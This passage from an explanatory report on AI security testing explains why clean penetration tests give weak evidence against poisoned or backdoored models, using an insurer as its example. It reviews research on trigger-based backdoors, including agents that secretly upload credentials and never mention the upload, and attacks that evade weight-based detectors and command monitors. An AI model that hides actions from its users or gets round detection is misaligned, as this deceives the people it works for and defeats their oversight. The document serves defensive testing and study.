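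Another case concerns container registries, which store software packaged with everything it needs to run, sometimes including a model. Trend Micro, the security company that submitted the case, says it is based on a real data-poisoning attack on a model hosted in a container. During the research, Trend Micro found over 8,000 registries exposed to the internet. About 70% allowed write access, and the company counted 1,453 AI models that attackers could also have exploited. These figures count vulnerable systems, some of which may never have been attacked. They suggest that the most basic test in this section, trying to write to a system that should not allow it, would often succeed.

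In the ShadowRay case, unknown attackers exploited Ray, an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work across a cluster. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender had permission, and over seven months the attackers used it to run jobs of their choice with access to companies' production clusters. Security scans left the flaw out because people disputed whether it was a vulnerability or a feature, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research centre.

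MITRE records that the attackers stole computing power and exposed sensitive data, including access tokens for Hugging Face, a site where companies publish and store models. According to the ATLAS record, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, an attacker could have used these tokens to replace a victim's models with malicious ones. The researchers found cryptocurrency miners on the clusters, but this does not establish whether anyone also replaced a model.

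A scanner that did not check for the disputed flaw would have given a Ray user a clean result. A human tester could have found the problem by submitting a harmless job and seeing it run, without having to decide whether it counted as a vulnerability.

Attackers were still using the flaw two years later. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), of the security firm Oligo, found an active campaign in early November 2025 and named it ShadowRay 2.0. The attackers distributed malware through the code-hosting service GitLab and made the Ray clusters they seized part of a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes the researchers as counting more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of their first discovery. The exposed servers were not necessarily compromised,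 and Oligo sells protection against such attacks. Still, an insurer that runs Ray has good reason to include this flaw in its next penetration test.

### Whether attackers prefer simple means

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* why cases like these look so ordinary. A gradient measures how a model's output would change with each small change to its input. Researchers use gradients to find tiny alterations that fool a model, but computing them normally requires white-box access or a good substitute model. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely take this trouble. They use whichever method achieves their goal with the least time and money. Because the model is only one component of a larger system, they can often bypass it or fool it with a simple trick.

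Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) reported in their conference talk that they had found no incident in the public AI Incident Database that involved gradients. They also examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the rest included the cropped and blurred images described earlier. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so a ranking by time might have been quite different.

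They also describe Facebook's spam detection, whose early layers block high-volume attacks before they reach the most sophisticated models. Spammers also get no immediate answer from the system, which slows trial and error. Similar conditions apply in network security. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited Apruzzese and colleagues to show that there was no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

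This is a good argument for ordinary security testing. An attacker who can write to the insurer's training folder has no reason to attack the classifier mathematically, so the insurer should restrict write access to that folder before paying specialists to try such attacks. ShadowRay fits the argument because the attackers controlled expensive training clusters and researchers found them mining cryptocurrency.

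The argument gives less reason to think poisoning is rare, because its evidence is mostly about evasion, where an analyst can often examine the phishing page or the spam afterwards. When a fraud ring's backdoor works, the insurer has the ring's claims on file as paid and honest. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, says such attacks are hard to detect partly because the poisoned data is stealthy, the model's behaviour is camouflaged and existing defences are limited. An incident database can contain only attacks that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how likely a poisoning is to come to light, but if the chance were 2%, an invented figure, thirty poisonings would leave no record about 55% of the time. An empty record would be unsurprising even if poisoning were fairly common. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to notice because somebody has to pay for the computing time it uses.

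Poisoning does not have to be sophisticated either. The ring that files genuine claims through one garage for several months needs patience and a cooperative mechanic. If attackers prefer simple means, some may well poison models that way, and the simplest way is often through a writable folder or a leaked key that a penetration tester can find. Once the insurer has fixed those, the public claims form may become the easiest route. Testing permissions will not reveal a problem with the form, because the ring is allowed to file claims.

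On one of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They also accept that powerful attackers may target the models themselves in future. Whether an attack is too expensive depends on the reward, and a ring that expects years of payouts from staged accidents can afford a lot of preparation.

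## Why a clean penetration test does not show that a model is unpoisoned

Suppose the insurer's testers report that nobody without permission can write to the training folder or the model registry, and that the classifier and the support agent gave acceptable answers to several thousand test queries. The insurer then has decent evidence that the folder and registry are protected from unauthorized writes. It has much less evidence that its models are free of poisoning, and almost none that they are free of a backdoor. The argument for this has four premises.

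1. A backdoored model behaves normally when its trigger is absent.
2. The tester does not know the trigger.
3. There are too many possible triggers to try.
4. The poisoning may have happened earlier, at a supplier outside the test's scope.

Therefore, passing a query-based test is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

Premises 1 to 3 explain why testers would probably see nothing wrong even if the model had a backdoor. Premise 4 explains why the testers' failure to find a way to tamper with the model does not show that nobody has tampered with it. The argument applies to testers who can only query the model, and it does not imply that the model is probably poisoned. If the insurer had good reason to put the chance of a backdoor at one in a thousand before the test, its estimate should be about the same afterwards.

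### Normal behaviour without the trigger

Premise 1 is partly true by definition, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) states it formally. Experiments are needed to establish whether attackers can make backdoored models in practice and how much training data they must control to do so.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, which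 was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The researchers then gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity (how improbable the text was). Text was already noticeably broken at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. In these experiments, 250 documents worked even on the largest models, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

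Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Without the trigger, it stayed in English as reliably as before. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what the insurer does with its support agent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with the trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. When they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%. One Llama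 model, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of them with it. Its benchmark scores fell, but those of a model fine-tuned without any poison fell further, so a tester who treated lower scores as a sign of poisoning would have picked the unpoisoned model.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, a behaviour that is easy to teach and of little use for theft. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. They also found that further clean training weakens a backdoor. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly with more training on clean text, and in one Llama experiment a long run of clean fine-tuning brought the success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the rate to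 below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

Other studies have had mixed results on whether clean training eliminates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor that had entered during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a smaller one. Further reinforcement learning did not lower the success rate any more.

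The most worrying result comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that issues terminal commands. Any file path containing "anthropic" was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered prompts. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests, and its capability scores were about the same as an unpoisoned model's.

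However, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run. So nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant a harmful action that survives the rest of training.

None of this much helps a tester who lacks the trigger. A backdoor that works on 40% of triggered inputs is just as invisible on inputs without the trigger as one that works every time. If clean training removes the backdoor completely, premise 1 no longer applies, but the model is then clean.

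### What a run of clean answers proves

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates the tester's difficulty with a small model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" The model normally answers correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, it agrees with whatever the user suggests, but only if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%. The only way to find the phrase by testing is to guess it.

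Testers often make up for what they don't know by sending many queries. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent queries all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a tester who has seen no failure in *n* queries can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

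Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI. If a model passes all 520 prompts of a common safety benchmark, its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174.

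The queries must be independent, and often they aren't. Testers tend to write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the next. Kaur calculates that if each template has 25 variants and the results within a template are even slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the prompts provide only as much evidence as about 29% as many independent ones. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the previous answer, they count as one trial for this purpose.

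A more serious limitation for backdoors is that the bound covers only inputs like those tested. Suppose the testers hold 3,000 ordinary customer conversations with the support agent and see no misbehaviour. They can be fairly confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 such conversations. But an attacker who knows the trigger will put it in every message, and the same agent may then misbehave every time. In Kaur's formal statement of the point, a perfect result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester has some reason to think the two are linked.

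*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises a similar concern about published safety results, noting that a 0% reported without a denominator may not even mean zero failures. If the insurer's testers write "no failures in 3,000 queries", they should also state how they chose the queries and what they would have counted as a failure.

### Counting the possible triggers

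Testers are unlikely to guess the trigger and include it among the test inputs, even if they know that it is three tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possibilities. If the attacker chose at random, a million different guesses, sent one at a time, would have a one in 125 million chance of including the trigger. At a thousand guesses per second, the testers would need about 4,000 years to try every possibility.

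Some known triggers are longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a public model whose makers planted a harmless trigger of nine Latin tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would allow about 2 × 10⁴² sequences of that length.

In the earlier example of the insurer's web portal, a clean report lowered the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 9%, because the testers would have found the flaw nine times out of ten. Here they would find the backdoor about once in 125 million tries, so a clean report would leave the chance of a backdoor at almost exactly 50%.

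The testers could cover more possibilities by putting many guesses into each prompt. A prompt of 100,000 tokens contains nearly 100,000 overlapping three-token sequences, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly affects whether it works. A million prompts of this length would cover up to 0.08% of the possibilities, about 100,000 times the earlier fraction of 8 × 10⁻⁹. But the model would have to process 100 billion tokens of nonsense, and the test would work only if the backdoor still had a visible effect when its trigger was surrounded by that nonsense.

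The tester also has to recognise when a guess has worked. If the tester adds the fraud ring's phrase, "the indicator was still ticking", to an honest claim, the low score looks correct. The tester would have to try each guess on a claim that the classifier ought to flag.

A trigger need not be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions research in which the trigger is several pieces spread over a conversation, and other research in which it is the act of fine-tuning the model. If the insurer tests the downloaded model before fine-tuning it, no prompt will reveal the second kind of backdoor, because the bad behaviour appears only after fine-tuning.

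### Poisoning that happened before the test

Penetration testers examine the insurer's systems as they are during the test, but somebody may have poisoned the support agent's model before the insurer downloaded it. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiments can only get documents into the text that a developer collects from the web. The attacker never accesses the developer's computers, but the backdoor still reaches the finished agent.

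In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) consider the shorter route, in which the attacker publishes a doctored model that does well on standard benchmarks. In both cases, the attack doesn't depend on the permissions on the insurer's training folder, so testers who find those permissions in order have learned nothing about the weights the insurer downloaded.

Poisoning inside the insurer can also predate the test. Perhaps every clerk could write to the training folder until last spring, when an engineer noticed and locked it. This year's testers correctly report that the folder is locked. But the insurer trains each new classifier on several years of claims, including any false ones somebody added before the engineer locked the folder.

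How much premise 4 matters depends on the model. The insurer trains its classifier from scratch, so no model supplier can have planted anything in it, although customers and garages still write the claims. If the insurer could also show that nobody could ever have tampered with those records, a clean test of the pipeline would be real evidence that the classifier is clean. It cannot realistically show this for the support agent, because somebody else collected most of the agent's training text.

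### How far the objections go

The count of possible triggers assumes that the attacker picks one at random, but real attackers have reasons not to. They may want a phrase that looks natural in a claim, or one that customers will type without being asked. Braun and colleagues made the word "cool" a trigger in a model that generates text and images, and the model inserted a brand or a political symbol in 55% of its responses to prompts containing the word. A tester who tried 20,000 common English words five times each would have had a 98% chance of setting off the trigger at least once, but would still have had to notice the inserted logo or symbol. Premise 3 is therefore false for triggers that are a single common word.

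The number of plausible trigger phrases grows quickly with length. The same list gives 3.2 × 10²¹ five-word sequences. Even if only one in a trillion made sense in an insurance claim (an invented figure), over three billion would remain, and a tester making a million guesses would find the right one about 0.03% of the time.

Sometimes a tester can guess what kind of trigger an attacker would want. The file-path trigger in Hu and colleagues' work was aimed at one company, and it worked almost equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. A tester would probably have set it off by using that company's real file names, but would have missed it on a neutral copy with invented names. The insurer's testers should include its name, its internal file paths and the names of its garages in their prompts. This takes little effort and means premise 2 is not absolute, but it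 helps only against an attacker who targeted this insurer.

Another objection is that inputs other than the exact trigger can activate a backdoor, so a tester only needs to get close to the trigger. There is good evidence for this. The Llama model that complied with 96% of triggered requests also misbehaved on about 7% of prompts containing a phrase that resembled the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that alternative trigger words also activated the hidden behaviour, and *Patronus* (2025) searched for triggers and found unintended ones in several backdoored models.

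Leakage weakens premise 1, because the model sometimes misbehaves without the exact trigger, and premise 3, because more inputs can reveal the backdoor to a tester. If a million variants of a three-token trigger also worked, the chance that a million random guesses would include a working one would rise from 8 × 10⁻⁹ to about 8 × 10⁻³, or 0.8%. A clean report would still be weak evidence, but testers who had some idea of where to look could have a much better chance of finding the backdoor.

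It is hard to predict how much a given model will leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoored model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one came near the subject, with a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Attackers can also train a model to behave normally on inputs that almost match the trigger, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives as one reason automated scanners may miss a trigger. Souly and colleagues found that some of the leakage disappeared when they continued training Pythia on clean text.

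Testers can also use the model's answers to guide their search. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt. The conversation may then reach the small region of inputs where the backdoor is active, which is less likely if the tester keeps repeating one prompt. This method needs only query access, so if it works well on realistic backdoors, it would weaken premise 3 for testers without special privileges.

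Date triggers are the clearest case in which a tester can find a backdoor. A backdoor may become active on a certain day, as SilentCall does. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, and a tester who controls the clock and the date in the system prompt can try them all in an afternoon. For a trigger that is only a date, premise 3 fails completely. The tester still has to think of varying the date, and has to give the model the right task on each day. If the support agent pays refunds to the wrong account after 1 March, a tester who changes the date but asks only about opening hours will miss the backdoor. An attacker can also combine a date with a phrase, and then the tester has to guess both.

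These objections show that the strength of the evidence varies a great deal with the kind of backdoor. The insurer could roughly measure that strength for some backdoors by using a positive control, as Kaur recommends, in which evaluators try their procedure on a model known to have the problem. The insurer could plant ten harmless backdoors in ten copies of its support agent and ask the testers to find them. If they found three, a clean report on the real agent would lower a 50% suspicion to about 41%. This modest reduction would apply only to backdoors similar to the planted ones.

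### Poisoning that ordinary validation catches

The argument so far assumes that the bad behaviour is rare in the inputs that people test, which isn't true of much poisoning. Before putting each month's fraud classifier into service, the insurer can run it on a fixed set of settled claims that it never uses for training. Suppose the set contains 10,000 claims, 500 of them fraudulent, and experienced adjusters have checked all the labels. An unpoisoned classifier catches about 400 of the frauds. The table uses invented numbers to show how four kinds of poisoning might change this result.

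| What the attacker does | Result on the 10,000 checked claims | Does validation catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reverses thousands of labels in the training data | The classifier catches 300 frauds, not 400 | Yes, from the overall figures |
| An employee relabels windscreen frauds as honest | It catches 370 frauds and misses nearly all the windscreen ones | Yes, if the insurer breaks the figures down by type of claim |
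| A ring builds up a good record for one garage | The set contains two claims from that garage, both honest | Probably not |
| A ring plants a trigger phrase | Claims with the phrase are honest, and the classifier passes them | No |

Kaur's calculations support the optimistic answers in the table. If a model misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 299 independent tests will reveal it at least 95% of the time. Such a model would pass 520 independent tests only about 0.5% of the time, so passing all 520 is strong evidence against a problem this common. If the rate is 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 queries for the same chance of detection, which an insurer with a database full of old claims can still run. Such testing is therefore useful even though it misses backdoors.

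A healthy classifier also makes mistakes, so one missed fraud does not show that the model was poisoned. The insurer should run the new version and earlier ones on the same claims and look at which decisions changed. Retraining always changes a few. If it usually changes 50 and this month it changed 400, mostly in the same direction, the insurer should find out why before the new version goes live. The comparison should include a version from at least a year ago as well as last month's, because a patient attacker could lower the detection rate by half a percentage point each month without any single change looking unusual.

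Breaking the figures down works for windscreen claims because there are plenty of them, but it works badly for individual garages. Most garages will have only one or two claims in the set, so we can learn little about how the classifier handles claims from any one of them.

More data of the same kind would not expose the backdoor. The ring planted the trigger phrase in genuine claims, so every checked claim that contains it is honest, and passing it counts as a correct answer even when the backdoor caused it. The insurer would need a fraudulent claim containing the phrase to expose the backdoor, and the ring has no reason to file one until it is ready to use the backdoor.

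## What testers can learn with access to the weights, data and training pipeline

A tester who can only send queries is unlikely to find an unknown trigger. The insurer can also give its testers the weights of both models, download the open-weight model from which it built the support agent, and rerun its own training jobs on any data it chooses. Researchers have built backdoor detectors that use each kind of access, and many work well on the backdoors used to test them. These detectors often do worse against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

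### A backdoor in an agent's tool calls

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent that runs commands on a computer and compared four ways to detect it. In their scenario, the attacker trains and publishes an open-weight agent, and the victim downloads it because it scores well. After the agent has worked well for a few weeks, the victim stops checking each command and reads only the agent's summaries.

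The researchers had language models write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by issuing commands, then made two copies of each. In the harmless copy, the system message gives a year before 2026. In the poisoned copy, the year is 2026, and the assistant issues one extra command, which uploads the machine's environment variables (where programs often keep passwords and keys) to the attacker's storage. The assistant's next message is the same in both copies, so it never mentions the upload. A model trained on these conversations learns not to mention the upload, without any reward for omitting it.

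Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, taking about half an hour for each on four graphics processors. When the system message gave the year as 2026, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at least 99.6% of 1,000 test conversations. When it gave an earlier year, they issued it in at most 0.6%. The poisoned agents never mentioned the upload in their replies, while the original models, given a conversation that already contained it, mentioned it in over 90% of theirs. The poisoned agents nearly always issued the malicious command alongside the one the user wanted, so they still did the work the user had asked for.

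The researchers trained 161 versions of the smaller agent with different numbers of poisoned and harmless conversations to find out how many poisoned ones the attack needs. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No version with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, and success became common from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The figure of 750 comes from one model and one malicious command, so the insurer shouldn't assume that a smaller number of suspicious records is safe.

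The attacker also needs enough harmless conversations to keep the backdoor hidden. When the poisoned conversations did not outnumber the harmless ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The other 20 would be easy to catch in ordinary use.

Benchmarks did not reveal the attack, because they average over ordinary inputs, on which a backdoored agent behaves like any other. The researchers ran 18 benchmarks and looked most closely at four that measure safety, bias or truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the larger poisoned agent scored 55.6%, and a clean agent trained only on the harmless conversations scored 55.3%. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, the poisoned agent did better than the clean one. It scored almost eight points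 lower on a test of social bias, but the smaller poisoned agent showed no such gap, and with only one clean agent of each size, the difference could be chance.

A tester with query access could have found this date trigger by varying the year, but only if they checked the commands as well as the replies.

### Watching the commands

A monitor that checks each tool call before it runs needs the least access of any detector. It does not need the model's weights, so the insurer could use it even with an agent rented from a supplier. In Pallakonda and colleagues' design, a small classifier labels each call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. For critical calls, a language-model judge then checks whether the user's request in the conversation justifies the call.

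The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 calls, 3,181 of them malicious. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. Adding the judge cut the false-positive rate to 1.73%, and the monitor still caught every malicious call. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, reviewers would see about 173 false alarms for each real one, compared with about 1,635 from the classifier alone. Reviewing 173 would be a lot of work but might be feasible.

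The judge added about half a second to each call on average. It had to read 42.9% of the test calls, partly because almost a third of them were malicious. In ordinary traffic, where nearly all calls are harmless, the share would be closer to 16%.

The 100% detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 3,181 malicious calls were the same command. The test shows that the monitor recognises that command in a wide range of conversations. The command was not in the classifier's training data, which is encouraging, but how well it detects other commands is unknown.

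An adaptive attacker would try to make the malicious call look like part of the job. The smallest judge the researchers tried missed two calls that the classifier had flagged, and in both conversations the user happened to be asking about cloud storage credentials. Pallakonda and colleagues note that a topic could serve as the trigger just as well as a date, so an attacker could choose that topic and have the malicious call fit the conversation every time. The insurer's agent has a similar problem with refunds, because a refund to a fraudster's account is the same kind of call as a refund to a customer's. A monitor can only tell them apart if it can check which account is the right one.

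### Running the weights

Testers who have the weights can run the model with settings that its users would never choose. A language model picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, its output is more erratic, and a backdoored model may misbehave without its trigger.

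Pallakonda and colleagues tried this on their agents with untriggered prompts. At temperature 2, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts, and the clean agents never did in 12,000 attempts. At the lowest rate, a tester would need roughly 145 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, which is much better than guessing triggers.

However, the researchers recognised the command by searching for text they had put there themselves. A real tester would have to spot a malicious command among the many odd ones a model produces at high temperature. The monitor's classifier might do this, but the paper does not test the classifier with high-temperature sampling on other payloads.

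Some of the agents had a second round of training that penalised the malicious command on untriggered prompts. They leaked the command less often, but the rate at temperature 2 never fell below 2%. That training sampled answers at a temperature of only 0.3. An attacker who expected the probe could try penalising leaks at the high temperatures the probe uses, but nobody knows yet how well that would work.

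Other backdoors may not leak at all. *TARE* (2026) describes a backdoor with a 100% attack success rate whose planted output was a sequence of random tokens. The researchers drew 300,000 samples from the model without the trigger, at several temperatures, and found no eight-token piece of the planted text in any of them.

Microsoft's scanner instead searches for leaked training examples, because language models memorise some of their training text and poisoned examples contain the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) first tries to extract such examples from the suspect model. It then treats strings that recur in the extracted text as possible triggers and ranks them by their effect on the model's output probabilities and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how much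 each token influences the others. A trigger tends to attract an unusual amount of attention. The scanner never retrains the model, and the tester does not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour beforehand.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. If the insurer thought there was a 50% chance that its agent had a fixed-output backdoor, a clean scan would lower that to about 11%. That is close to what a good penetration test achieved for a flaw in the web portal. With only 13 clean models, though,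 the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner for open-weight models.

The 11% figure no longer applies if the attacker uses a different kind of poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released scanner on 18 models whose poisoning affected a whole task, without any trigger phrase, and the scanner flagged none of them. Their median detection score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models. However, the text the scanner extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted, biased content. A tester who read that text as well as the verdict would have had a good chance of noticing something wrong.

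In the same paper, the scanner extracted nothing useful from two models that did have triggers, with an attack success rate of 100%. These models had been trained to reproduce only the answers, not the prompts. A model trained this way doesn't learn to write prompts, so it is unlikely to write out a trigger that occurs only in them. SilentCall's training also didn't teach the model to reproduce the system and user messages, and its trigger is in the system message. An attacker who controls training can therefore choose this ordinary setting and perhaps escape the scanner, apparently without weakening the backdoor.

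Testers could also work backwards from the model's behaviour to find a backdoor. Algorithms that adjust a candidate trigger step by step until the model misbehaves have worked poorly on language models, because text changes in discrete jumps and the tester doesn't know which misbehaviour to aim for. In one public competition, the best methods recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner called BAIT that searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. BAIT assumes that a backdoored model will complete the whole planted output if given an ordinary prompt and the first token of that output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are only 50,000 places to start, far fewer than there are possible triggers.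 The method suits backdoors that always produce the same text, but not those that write a different piece of insecure code each time, because there is no fixed output to find.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted model

Testers who have a second model they trust can compare the suspect model with it. Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, so a change alone is not evidence of poisoning. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore check whether the suspect model's weights changed more than those of a clean model fine-tuned the same way but only on harmless data.

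They measure the change in each block of weights with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For the smaller agent, the largest value was 0.0067 with poisoning and 0.0030 without, and for the larger agent it was 0.0410 and 0.0280. The poisoned agents had trained for about twice as many steps, which explains part of the difference. After the same number of steps, the poisoned values were still 1.95 and 1.25 times the clean ones.

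This audit is hard to use in practice because the tester has to repeat the suspect agent's fine-tuning without the poison. That requires knowing how the publisher did it, and a malicious publisher can lie. The researchers also trained only one clean agent of each size, so they could not tell how much clean agents differ from one another, and a ratio of 1.25 might be within the normal range.

Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* examines whether a tester can read the trigger itself from the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning. It then calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning made "ledger" a trigger, the changes should act unusually strongly on that token.

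On its own, this ranking is nearly useless because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change in similar ways. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes a few clean versions and measures how many standard deviations each token's score is above the clean versions' average. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". A tester could then try likely phrases around that word and confirm the backdoor in minutes.

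Khilar wrote down the procedure before applying it, unchanged, to new triggers. In two small models, it found a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It also succeeded on 12 of 14 backdoors when the attacker avoided changing the early layers, and on 10 of 12 when the attacker disguised this by retraining those layers on clean data.

Khilar then built attacks against the method itself. In one, the attacker plants the backdoor without changing any of the layers the method reads, or some layers beyond them, then fills all of these with other weights so that they don't look untouched. Recovery fell to 0 of 16. When the filling was random noise of the right size, the backdoor still worked every time. In another attack, the training process penalised the model for scoring high on Khilar's own measure, and recovery again fell to zero with no loss to the attacker. An attacker who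 has read the paper can therefore defeat the method while giving up almost nothing, but one who hasn't may well be caught.

Another limitation is that Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned fine-tuning from weights alone, in which accuracy was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than guessing at 7 billion. Customer support agents often use models with 7 billion parameters or more.

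Comparing a model with its base also misses any backdoor already in the base, since subtraction removes whatever they share. If the insurer compares its finished agent with the model it downloaded, it checks only its own fine-tuning. To check the downloaded model the same way, it would need a version from before the suspected poisoning, which it may not be able to get.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai avoid some of this difficulty in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, because their trusted model does not have to be the suspect's ancestor. They compare activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The tester takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of these prompts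 triggers the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

The difference is large on prompts near the trigger as well as on the trigger itself, so the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. In the backdoored model that reacts to an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter, the difference on ordinary prompts about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average for the 518 groups of test prompts. A tester would see that topic near the top of the ranking and could start experimenting. For all eight backdoored models in the study, the real trigger also stood out clearly from harmless prompts.

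A few of the 518 groups were deliberately placed near the triggers, so a tester with a fully generic set might see less. The method also depends on the trigger having a meaning. An arbitrary string of characters has no neighbouring topics, so the tester would need the string itself.

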